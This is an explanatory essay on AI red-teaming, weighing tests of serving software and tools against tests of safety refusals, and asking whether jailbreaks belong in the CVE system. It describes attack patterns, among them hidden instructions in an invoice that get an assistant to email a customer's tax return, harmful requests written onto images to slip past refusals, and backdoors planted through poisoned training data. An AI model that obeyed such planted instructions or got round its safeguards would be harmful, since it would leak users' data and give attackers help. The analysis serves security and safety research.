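# Should AI red-teaming target safety refusals, and is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

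## Safety refusals, red-teaming and vulnerability databases

AI red-teaming is the testing of artificial intelligence systems by people who act as attackers, trying to make a system fail before a real attacker does. The term covers two different jobs. In system red-teaming, testers attack what surrounds a language model, meaning the tools it can call, the permissions it holds, the data it can reach and the software that runs it. In refusal red-teaming, they write to the model as a user would and try to get answers that its developer wanted it to withhold, such as working malware. A way of getting such an answer is called a jailbreak.

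Practitioners disagree about how much effort the second job deserves, and about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability in the computer security sense. The label matters because computer security already has a system for handling vulnerabilities. It includes a public list of numbered entries called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), organisations that assign the numbers, a severity scale, and customs about who hears of a flaw first. If jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, people can use this system for them; otherwise somebody has to build something else or do without. Much of the disagreement is about which part of an AI system failed and who is responsible for that part, so it helps to know what lies between a user's question and the reply.

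### The path of one request

A hypothetical company sells bookkeeping software and puts an assistant on its website. The assistant uses a general-purpose language model that the company licenses from an AI developer and runs on its own machines. A customer asks the assistant whether her landlord's March invoice has gone through.

The customer's question first reaches the serving software, which engineers also call inference infrastructure. These programs load the model into memory, queue requests, put the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) before the customer's words and pass both to the model. They can have the same kinds of flaws as other software. If they handle an input badly, an outsider may be able to run commands on the machine, and the model's good behavior then offers little protection. Often neither the company nor the AI developer wrote this software, but the company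 chooses the version, configures it and has to install the updates.

Next the question goes to a safety classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model that only estimates how likely a text is to fall into a harmful category. If the estimate is above a threshold, the customer gets a stock refusal and the large model never receives the request. In this example the developer supplies the classifier and the company sets the threshold. The classifier can mistakenly let a harmful request through or stop a harmless one.

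The invoice question passes and goes to the model. The model's response depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer set by training. That training included refusal training, in which the developer fine-tuned the model on requests it should decline until it became likely to decline similar ones. Refusal training only changes which response is likely, so the model will sometimes answer a request it should decline, or decline one it should answer.

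The model needs the customer's records to answer a question about the invoice, but it cannot open files itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format. An ordinary program reads the call, fetches the invoice and adds its contents to the prompt. The company wrote this program and sets its permissions. If the program can open every customer's folder when it needs only one, any confusion in the model can leak other customers' records. The fetched invoice is also a weak spot, because its text enters the same stream as the company's instructions and the customer's question, which lets whoever wrote the invoice write part of the prompt.

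The last step is an output check, which may be a second pass through a classifier or a set of fixed rules about what an answer may contain. The company controls this check and may have omitted it or set it to look for the wrong thing. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that occur in software and hardware, covers this failure in entry 1426. The entry describes a product that uses a generative AI component but does too little to check the output against the product's own security, content or privacy policy.

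Many companies send each request to the AI developer's servers instead of running a model themselves. The developer then operates the model, the serving software and the classifiers, while the company controls only its system prompt, its tools and their permissions. The steps are the same as when a company runs its own model, but different people can repair them.

### Refusals inside and outside the model

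When an assistant refuses a request, the user usually can't tell whether the model declined or a classifier blocked the request first. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the two in its account of Claude Fable 5. It describes the classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model and detect and block dangerous uses. A model's safeguards include several layers: these classifiers, the safety training of the model itself, access controls that limit who may use what, and offline monitoring to find misuse after the fact.

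A developer can make a classifier stricter or looser by changing its threshold. Anthropic set the threshold for Fable 5 so that a request about computer security has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company calls this a safety margin. It is wider than on earlier models, and Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will block some perfectly benign work. Refusal training, by contrast, changes the model's weights, so a developer who wants the model to refuse more has to train it again and then test whether it has become worse at something else.

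A jailbreak may defeat either mechanism or both. A disguised request can look harmless to the classifier but still be refused by the model, or the model may comply and the output check may catch the answer. An attacker needs a single attempt that passes every layer to get a harmful answer from the finished assistant. Testing the model without its classifiers therefore measures only refusal training, and a success there doesn't show that a customer of the bookkeeping company could do the same. Anthropic's definition of a jailbreak covers unusual ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, without specifying which safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests.

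### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but normally the victim in a prompt injection. In an injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the model follows them against the interests of the person or company it is working for.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complains at the start of *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Simon Willison, the programmer who gave prompt injection its name, distinguishes the two by how the attack works, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt that the application's developer wrote. Jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the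 model. Willison holds that an attack isn't prompt injection unless it combines trusted and untrusted text. He took the name from SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

Willison's test doesn't fully determine who is attacking whom. The Luxembourg incident-response centre CIRCL keeps a vulnerability database, and its *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 vulnerabilities under the prompt-injection type. In one of them, a logged-in user of a program named OpsTree REMS can get the assistant to disclose its hidden system prompt. The user is the attacker, but the label is correct by Willison's test because the application's trusted prompt was combined with untrusted text. Whether the disclosure is harmful depends on the product. Anthropic, for example, publishes its own system prompts and sees no cybersecurity risk in a user extracting one.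 For deciding what red-teamers should test, the attacker and the victim matter more than the label, because they determine who has been wronged and who has a motive to pay for the repair.

### How red-teaming came to mean both

Red-teaming is much older than language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report what needed repair. After the attacks of September 2001, such exercises expanded to include breaking into buildings and deceiving staff.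 By then the target was a whole organisation and everything it relied on, and the red team could exploit any weakness it found.

The target of red-teaming narrowed with the arrival of language models. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had come from the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The definition they cite for language models has participants interact with the model under test and look for incorrect or harmful behaviour, which a person can do from a chat window without touching a server. The term also kept its security meaning, so it now covers both the work of an engineer who probes the serving software for a way in and that of a contractor who tries to talk a model out of its refusals.

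Majumdar and colleagues propose separating a macro level, the system, from a micro level, the model. Their macro level includes much more than a security engineer would mean by testing a system. It covers seven stages, from a product's inception to its retirement, and they say a red team should first ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

### How a software vulnerability becomes a public record

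The CVE list dates from 1999. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains it with sponsorship from the Department of Homeland Security. Each entry covers one vulnerability in particular code, so suppliers, researchers and administrators who use the same number know they mean the same flaw.

Under the CVE Program's *Researcher Reservation Guidelines*, a researcher who finds a flaw first tells the supplier, then works out which organisation should assign a CVE number. The organisations that can do so, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), include software companies, open-source projects, national incident-response teams and firms that run bug bounties (rewards for reported flaws). The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the right of first refusal to the CNA whose remit fits best. This is often the supplier of the faulty product, so the company with the most to lose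 from a record is often the first to decide whether there should be one.

A flaw can be assigned a number without the supplier's cooperation. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines to assign a number or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the number. If the supplier isn't a CNA, MITRE acts as the CNA of last resort. It prefers the request to come from the supplier but will accept a valid one from the discoverer.

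The CNA has to decide whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability, which roughly means that someone can exploit a weakness in a product and so harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also has to decide how many CVE numbers to assign. Two flaws that a supplier can fix independently should get separate numbers, while several products with the same vulnerable code share one.

The CVE number can stay reserved while the supplier works on a fix and the details are under embargo. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the affected vendors are told first and the public is told after a fix or an agreed delay. The CVE Program prescribes no disclosure policy, and CNAs should assign a number whether or not a fix is available. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, the CNA must reject the number. A CNA that does disclose it has 72 hours to publish the record, which must name at least one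 product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw in English and link to another public source. The record must also give the flaw's type or cause, though the CNA can add this later if it doesn't know it yet. A supplier who thinks the record is mistaken can challenge it, and the record may then carry a "disputed" tag.

Real records are terse. CVE-2024-3303, for example, which GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces, concerns GitLab, a platform where teams store code and discuss its faults. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion closed to outsiders. The record lists three ranges of affected versions, the first from 16.0 to just before 17.6.5, so an administrator can see at once whether to update. The record was published in February 2025 despite its 2024 number, since the year in a CVE number may be the year a CNA reserved it.

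The record also lists a weakness type, CWE-1427. Unlike a CVE number, which identifies one flaw in particular code, a CWE number identifies a kind of mistake that many programmers make. MITRE D3FEND's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines CWE-1427 as a weakness in which a product builds prompts from external data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. This is prompt injection, and CWE allows the number to be used for real vulnerabilities.

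The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In current versions, a score of 7.0 or more is "high" and one of 9.0 or more is "critical". The scorer answers fixed questions, some of which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out, such as whether the attacker needs privileges on the system, whether a victim has to do anything, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer on the vulnerable system and on others behind it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds such details to CVE records, warns in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS is not a measure of risk. The base score that the NVD assigns describes the flaw itself and doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it or how important the affected machine is. If a supplier announces a flaw without giving details, the NVD assumes the worst and enters 10.0, so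 that score can reflect either a very severe flaw or a lack of information.

Finally, the NVD attaches a machine-readable list of affected products, which an organisation's own tools can compare with what it has installed. The NVD used to aim to do all this for every record, but no longer does. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the NVD. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than ever before, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Since 15 April 2026 they have given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software used in the federal government and critical software. They also no longer routinely add their own score where the CNA has supplied one. Sending jailbreaks through the same channel would add to the backlog.

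### Three findings on one assistant

Suppose a researcher tests the bookkeeping company's assistant and reports three findings. The first is a bug in the serving software that lets the sender of a malformed request run commands of their choosing. In the second, an outsider sends a customer an invoice with a hidden instruction, and when she asks the assistant about the invoice, it emails her tax return to the outsider. In the third, the researcher poses as a customer and uses a jailbreak to get working instructions for malware.

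| Finding | Attacker | Victim | Control that failed | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-execution bug | Anyone who can send the server a request | The company, and every customer whose data the machine can reach | Input handling in the serving software | The software's maintainers, with a new version that the company installs |
| Leaked file | The author of the invoice | The customer who asked about it | The separation of instructions from data, and the limits on the email tool | The company, through permissions; the developer, in part, through training |
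| Jailbreak | The user | Whoever the malware is later used against, if anyone | Refusal training, the safety classifier and the output check | The developer, by retraining; the company, by tightening the classifier and the output check |

The code-execution bug is in the serving software and doesn't depend on what the model learned, so an attacker can exploit it without getting any output from the model. A CVE record would name the software, and every other company running the same version would look up the same number. After the update, an administrator can confirm the bug is fixed by checking the version.

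The leaked file closely resembles the GitLab case, and the CVE rules have a tag for products that, like this assistant, exist only as a hosted service. The company can close this particular route today by removing the email tool or by making the assistant ask the customer before it sends anything. But the model will still read instructions and data in one stream, so the next tool the company connects may open another route.

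In the jailbreak, the assistant gave text to the person who asked for it. No machine ran a stranger's commands, and no customer lost a file. How bad that is depends on whether the instructions work, what the person does with them, and whether they could have found them elsewhere as easily. It's also unclear which product is at fault. The bookkeeping company didn't need a model that knew about malware, but it licensed a general-purpose one, as the developer's other clients did. The same jailbreak may work on all their assistants or only on those with similar classifiers. The company could lower its classifier's threshold that same afternoon, but it would then turn away more customers with innocent questions. The developer could retrain the model, but the company would then have to switch models and find out what else had changed.

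## The case for testing tools and serving software first

The case for red-teaming the system first rests on testers' limited time. A bug in the serving software can give a stranger control of a machine that holds other people's records. The maintainers can fix it in one place, and everyone who runs the software can check whether they have the fix. A jailbreak gives some text to the person who asked for it, and a tester who reports one can expect to find another the following week. If one model refuses a request, the person can also download a different model and ask that. So a tester with only a week to test the bookkeeping assistant should spend it on the server and the email tool.

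Even if jailbreaks do harm, the case for testing tools and serving software first can rest on the premise that nobody can rely on a model's refusals, which most people who test refusals for a living would probably accept. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), members of Microsoft's AI red team, write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that anyone who gives a language model untrusted input must assume that it will produce arbitrary output and that it will reveal any private information in the input. A company that designs on this assumption gives its assistant only permissions whose abuse it could tolerate. It then learns little from another jailbreak, because its design already allows for one, but it does need to know if an email tool can write to any address.

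The premise has some mathematical support. The Microsoft team cites theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, however small, a long enough prompt will elicit it. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a newer proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

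A proof that such a prompt exists doesn't show how long an attacker would take to find it, though, and the Microsoft team cares mostly about that. The team holds that no system is foolproof and that security work aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth. By that standard, a refusal that takes a skilled person a month to get around is worth having. The proofs are a good reason to put limits outside the model, but they don't establish how much effort should go into the limits inside it.

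### What Microsoft's red team found

By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, including both bare models and full applications. It advises testers to start from the damage someone could do and work back to how they could do it. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction, and testing the model alone can't show that difference.

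One of the products processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program that decodes media files. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider can't reach directly. An attacker could upload a malicious video file and potentially reach internal resources. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. Better refusal training would not have helped, because the flaw was in the video decoder.

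The team's second example comes from outside researchers who studied encrypted traffic from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper could reconstruct the replies from the lengths of the tokens, the word fragments in which a model produces text. This attack didn't exploit a weakness in the model either, and only a safer way of transmitting the data could mitigate it.

Other attacks used the model to cause damage outside it. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections to identify an application's internal functions, used another injection to generate a script that called them, then ran the script to extract private user data. Someone testing only the model would have seen it write a script, which models ordinarily do.

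The team also found that simple attacks often work as well as ones that need much more computing. Much academic work on attacking models uses gradients to calculate, from a model's internals, how to change an input to get a chosen output. This takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. The team cites a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a machine-learning phishing filter, in which the attackers had cropped or masked images and stretched logos.

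This is the experience of one company's team, and the paper doesn't count its findings by type, so it can't show what share of serious flaws lay outside the model. The team located the weakness in conventional software in only one of its five case studies, the video decoder. In three others it blamed insufficient or improper safety training, and in the fifth a model's gender bias. The team also says that its operations have increasingly probed for harmful content. Jailbreaking is also a cheap attack against most models, according to the team, which notes that people share hand-written jailbreaks in online forums. The team's advice to attack the whole system is well supported, but it applies to refusals too, because they are part of that system.

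### The charge that testers look too narrowly

Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that AI red-teaming concentrates on the behaviour of individual models and neglects how models interact with applications, users and institutions. They also say that companies test what they have already built, whereas red teams were originally meant to challenge plans before anyone carried them out. They add that red-teaming is only for show if there is no process for fixing the problems it finds.

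They cite the Microsoft paper for the claim that many testers look too narrowly at models, so the two sources are less independent than they appear. They also don't ask anyone to stop testing models. They call the two levels complementary, want findings at each to guide work at the other, and concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically. A security engineer who quotes them in favour of testing servers first is using their criticism but omitting most of what they recommend.

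Some researchers who know jailbreaks well have a complaint closer to the engineer's. In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, one of them urges colleagues to move from jailbreak papers to problems where their work would make more difference. The essay acknowledges that jailbreak research draws people into the field and may eventually lead to breakthroughs. It criticizes academic papers that present one more jailbreak. A company testing its own product before release is in a different position, but the same reasoning about scarce effort applies.

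### NVIDIA on where a CVE belongs

The chip company NVIDIA extends the argument from testing to vulnerability records. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* starts from the CVE requirement that a vulnerability harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA describes a model as a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework (software) loads and runs it. It argues that the exploitable weaknesses are in the framework and the application, which are also where patches can be applied.

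NVIDIA sorts most proposals for a "model" CVE into three categories. Some describe ordinary bugs in the software that wraps or serves the model, such as careless session handling, and these should get CVEs under that software's name. Others concern the supply chain, such as tampered weights or a breach of the repository that distributes them, and NVIDIA would track those with supply-chain tools. The rest are statistical behaviours such as bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA says these fall outside the CVE definition and that application designers have to allow for them.

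NVIDIA thinks attacks on models follow the same pattern as blind SQL injection, in which the attacker can't read the database directly but can extract its contents one bit at a time with carefully chosen queries. The application passes these queries on without cleaning them, and the database answers each one as designed. Nobody files a CVE against the database, because the fault lies with the application that exposed it to raw queries.

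Whether a particular model should get a CVE then depends on two questions. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property (inference means running a trained model on an input). The second is whether the problem is unique to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost every case, and argues that a CVE would then only restate that models are susceptible to a known family of attacks.

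NVIDIA attributes several kinds of attack to failures in the application rather than the model. When an outsider copies a model by querying it, NVIDIA's view is that the application allowed too many queries or returned too much detail. When a model leaks training data, NVIDIA wants system-level remedies such as differential privacy, which is odd because engineers usually apply differential privacy to training data by adding noise while they train the model. When a jailbreak succeeds, NVIDIA considers the model to have run as trained and the application to have failed to detect or limit the hostile query.

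Some attacks hide malicious code in a model file, so that it runs when the framework loads the file. NVIDIA attributes these to the framework, which is consistent with existing practice. For example, NIST's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM, a program that serves language models. An attacker could run code on a server by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The record attributes the flaw to vLLM rather than to the model, and vLLM version 0.22.0 fixed it.

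NVIDIA allows one exception, for models trained on poisoned data. An attacker who slips malicious samples into the training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. A CVE may be useful in this case because the poisoned weights are a discrete artifact that people can identify and track, but even here NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain measures.

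The argument so far concerns where to file a finding, and a tester could accept all of it and still spend the week on jailbreaks. Where a finding is filed affects priorities because of what a record does once it exists, which is easiest to see in actual records.

### Two flaws and their records

MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) is the full entry for CVE-2024-3303, the GitLab prompt injection that exposed private issues. The flaw affects versions from 16.0 to before 17.6.5, from 17.7 to before 17.7.4, and from 17.8 to before 17.8.2. GitLab scored it 6.4 out of 10, a medium severity. The possible damage to confidentiality and integrity is high, but the attack is hard to carry out, and it requires an account with some privileges and an action by a victim. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that it knew of no exploitation and that attackers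 could not automate the attack.

The only remedy listed in the record is for administrators to upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later. An outside researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty, and GitLab published the record about ten months after reserving its number.

The record lists GitLab as the affected product, consistent with NVIDIA's view, and doesn't name a language model. The GCVE database's records of other prompt injections under the same weakness type look similar, including several for Salesforce's programming tools. One record does name a model, SWE-1. It describes how Windsurf, a coding assistant, would follow instructions hidden in a file name when using that model, but it still lists the affected product as Windsurf 1.10.7. The security firm Tenable assigned the record's number, and the record lists no fixed version.

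The fix in the GitLab entry may also look more final than it is. The entry lists the version in which the leak stopped but doesn't explain what GitLab changed, and outsiders can't read the discussions it links to. GitLab may have removed the assistant's access to private issues or blocked only the route the researcher found, and the administrator gets the same clear instruction in either case.

The flaw in serving software is a clearer example. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, it affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the program returned an error message that included a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where it is, and this leak reduced the guesses they needed from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could then use a second flaw, in a decoder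 for JPEG2000 images, to run commands on the server.

The second flaw has its own number, CVE-2025-9951, in line with the CVE rule that separately fixable flaws get separate records. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* scores the vLLM flaw at 9.8 and calls it critical, because an attacker needs no account and no action from a victim. Red Hat, which sells software that companies build on, lists three of its own AI products as exposed. It found no workaround that met its standards, so exposed operators had to install the fix.

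According to GitLab's advisory database, installations that don't serve a video model are unaffected. The bookkeeping company, whose assistant handles only text, could have ruled out the flaw in a few minutes without knowing anything about memory addresses, whereas nobody can rule out a jailbreak by checking their setup against an advisory.

Operators may not have long to check their systems after a flaw is disclosed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in April 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in LMDeploy, another program for serving models, less than 13 hours after its disclosure. It was a request forgery flaw, like the one in Microsoft's video product, and could expose internal networks and the services that hold a cloud machine's configuration. If a team finds such a bug before release, operators don't have to rush to fix it before attackers exploit it. This is probably the best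 practical argument for testing tools and serving software first.

### Why Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks

Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI in October 2023, and its staff explained in Dark Reading that December which findings qualified. Google would pay for a prompt injection that changed a victim's account without the victim noticing, but not for a jailbreak that produced forbidden content in the finder's own session. Google (2023) also excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer that anyone could find online.

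A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out. They typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be infeasible.

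Google also said its staff have trouble reproducing reports. Closely related models can answer the same prompt differently, and fine-tuning may change over time, so a problem can vanish and come back. Even under identical conditions, a prompt may work only once in a hundred tries, so someone who tries it ten times without success can't conclude that the report is wrong.

Some of these difficulties have little to do with harm. Duplicates are a problem because bounties pay the first reporter, and Google planned to avoid this by giving grants to selected researchers, partly to learn how to classify jailbreaks and judge their impact. Prompt injections are also hard to reproduce reliably, yet Google was paying for some of them. Google also said that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that researchers kept asking it to include them. The strongest reason for excluding jailbreaks applies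 when one affects only the user's own session, because the bounty staff then can't point to a victim.

Google kept the exclusion when it started a separate AI reward programme in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, asked people to report harmful content through each product's feedback button. The button records the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and to carry out long-term safety training across the whole model. Google evidently expected to deal with jailbreaks by retraining, and a bounty desk that passes single bugs to product teams is poorly suited to that.

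SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the new programme also excluded prompt injections as a category. But Google would pay up to $20,000 for an attack that altered a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that extracted sensitive data. Eligibility depended on the effect on someone else, regardless of the attacker's technique. Other vendors draw the boundary differently.

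### When the design includes refusing

NVIDIA's claim that a jailbroken model is performing as designed is hard to reconcile with refusal training, because a developer who fine-tunes a model to decline requests for malware intends it to decline them. In one of the Microsoft case studies, a model that read both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. The team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training. The developer probably didn't want the model to grant requests in an image that it would refuse as text.

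NVIDIA could reply that it means only that the model applied its trained parameters to the input and returned the result, but almost any machine works as designed in that sense. When an attacker exploits vLLM, the server's processor still carries out each instruction correctly. People call the flaw a vulnerability because vLLM did something its maintainers didn't intend. NVIDIA's exception raises the same difficulty, since a backdoored model also applies its parameters exactly as trained. It differs in that an attacker interfered with the training and left a set of weights that people can identify and replace.

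NVIDIA's argument is stronger on the other half of its question, whether a security property was violated. Under a strict reading, the malware jailbreak on the bookkeeping assistant didn't violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, even though the model failed to do what its developer wanted. This is close to Google's point about the user's own session, and it's a reasonable basis for keeping many jailbreaks off the CVE list. It doesn't determine how testers should spend their time, because a failure can fall outside the CVE definition and still help someone do serious harm.

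NVIDIA considers these weaknesses not unique enough to record, because every model has them. Google finds jailbreaks too specific to reproduce, since one may work on a model and fail on its close relative. Both can be right about different jailbreaks. But if a jailbreak works only on certain versions, a notice naming those versions would give operators useful information. Belonging to a known family doesn't normally rule out a CVE either. SQL injection is very old, and each new instance in a product can still get its own CVE number.

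### Where the SQL analogy breaks down

The comparison with a database suits the GitLab case fairly well, because GitLab built the application, decided what the assistant could read and issued the fix. An operator who licenses a model and connects it to private data is in the same position, and NVIDIA is right that blaming the model would excuse that operator too easily.

The analogy doesn't extend to the repair, though. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data. Language models have no equivalent. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend cleaning the inputs and training models to rank some instructions above others, but they say such techniques can only mitigate the risk. The application's author can't stop the model from confusing data with instructions, but can limit what a successful attack reaches,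 which is a good reason to test permissions.

Unlike databases, AI models are also trained by their developers to recognise and refuse dangerous requests, and customers build applications that rely on those refusals. If the bookkeeping assistant writes malware, NVIDIA's rule holds the company responsible for refusal training that only the AI developer can fix.

The analogy is weakest when one vendor sells the model and the application as a single service, as Google does with its Gemini apps. Blaming the application instead of the model then only shifts the blame from one team to another in the same company. NVIDIA says that a jailbreak succeeds because the application failed to detect or bound a hostile query. In a single service, the vendor runs the application and any classifiers in it, so by NVIDIA's reasoning the weakness is in the vendor's product. The CVE rules cover hosted services,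 so being hosted doesn't rule out a CVE. To exclude jailbreaks, NVIDIA would have to argue that they violate no security property, and that argument doesn't depend on the distinction between model and application.

A CVE record would do less for the users of such a service, who have no version to check and no update to install. But the vendor can change any layer, whether by retraining the model, tightening a classifier or withdrawing a tool. To choose among these changes, it has to know which requests get through all the layers together, and it can't learn that from tests of the serving software.

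## The case for testing refusals and safety classifiers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic, both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. With a universal jailbreak for computer security requests, a Fable 5 user would therefore have had much of Mythos 5 without having to steal its weights or break into a server.

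Refusal red-teaming matters most in cases like this, where a developer has based a release decision on its safeguards. In April Anthropic withheld an earlier model of the same class from the public, saying it first needed safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. By June it believed it had them. Checking that belief requires people who try hard to get past the safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the standard version of its Astra model with Daybreak Blue, a looser configuration for vetted security professionals. In one set of tasks, the model had to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates how to use a software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% in Daybreak Blue. A jailbreak might not recover the whole difference, because disguising a request can make the answer worse and a long task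 gives the classifiers many chances to interrupt. But recovering even half of it would give unvetted users a lot of help with writing exploits.

Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, mainly because they typically affect only the user's own session. That reason is weak when a jailbreak produces a working exploit, because the user can copy the exploit out of the session and use it against people who have never used the model.

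### Where safeguards are the only barrier

The shared-model argument applies when the developer runs the model on its own servers and people can't easily get the same capability elsewhere. It doesn't justify testing whether a chatbot can be made to swear, because developers don't reserve insults for customers vetted through a trusted access programme. A company may still want its assistant to be polite for the sake of product quality. The argument also doesn't cover facts that any search engine returns. Anthropic defines the danger as help that malicious people couldn't have got from other sources, such as internet search engines.

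How serious a jailbreak is also depends on what other AI models can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) discusses a jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported shortly before Fable 5 was suspended in June. It got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same work to less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities and all of them could produce the demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak got past Fable 5's safeguards without giving anyone a capability unique to Mythos 5. A jailbreak therefore isn't necessarily serious just because the model shares weights with a restricted one. Testers have to find out what the jailbroken model did that a freely available one couldn't.

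The argument for testing refusals and classifiers largely fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, presents two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained-in refusals from these models, and that users can switch off any classifiers around them. The developer also can't repair a jailbreak afterwards, because it no longer hosts the weights.

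Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on a hosted model can restrict access to its level of capability. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. As advocates of system testing point out, a person refused by today's best hosted model can download another model, but for now that model will be weaker.

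The Institute thinks such a delay is still worth having. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious actors can make practical use of it. Anthropic's restricted programme uses this time to let defenders search critical software for flaws with a Mythos-class model and fix them. A universal jailbreak of the public model would end the head start early. If the gap keeps shrinking, though, both the head start and the testing that protects it will be worth less.

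The AI developer therefore has a stronger reason to test refusals than most of its customers do. The bookkeeping company isn't guarding a restricted capability, and its customers' invoices are at greater risk from a bad server or an overpowered email tool. But suppose the model it licensed has rare skills in computer security, and the company set its classifier loosely to avoid annoying customers. An attacker will look for the weakest deployment, and a chat window on a bookkeeping website may then be the easiest way to reach those skills. So the developer has an interest in how its customers configure their classifiers, which it can't learn by testing only its own chatbot.

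### What refusal testers measure

The simplest measure is the share of attacks that a model refuses. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and computer security and ran them on successive models. Astra refused 91.5% of the computer security prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). For severe biological risks, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%.

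These results exaggerate the improvement, as OpenAI acknowledges. Attacker models wrote the prompts under instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used to generate training data, which is a reasonable check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style. It ran the tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so the figures measure refusal training alone.

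A high refusal rate can also give a false sense of safety, because attackers don't stop after one attempt. If attempts were independent, a model that refuses 91.5% of attacks would withstand ten in a row about 41% of the time and fifty in a row about 1% of the time. A model that refuses 59% would withstand ten in a row about 0.5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal.

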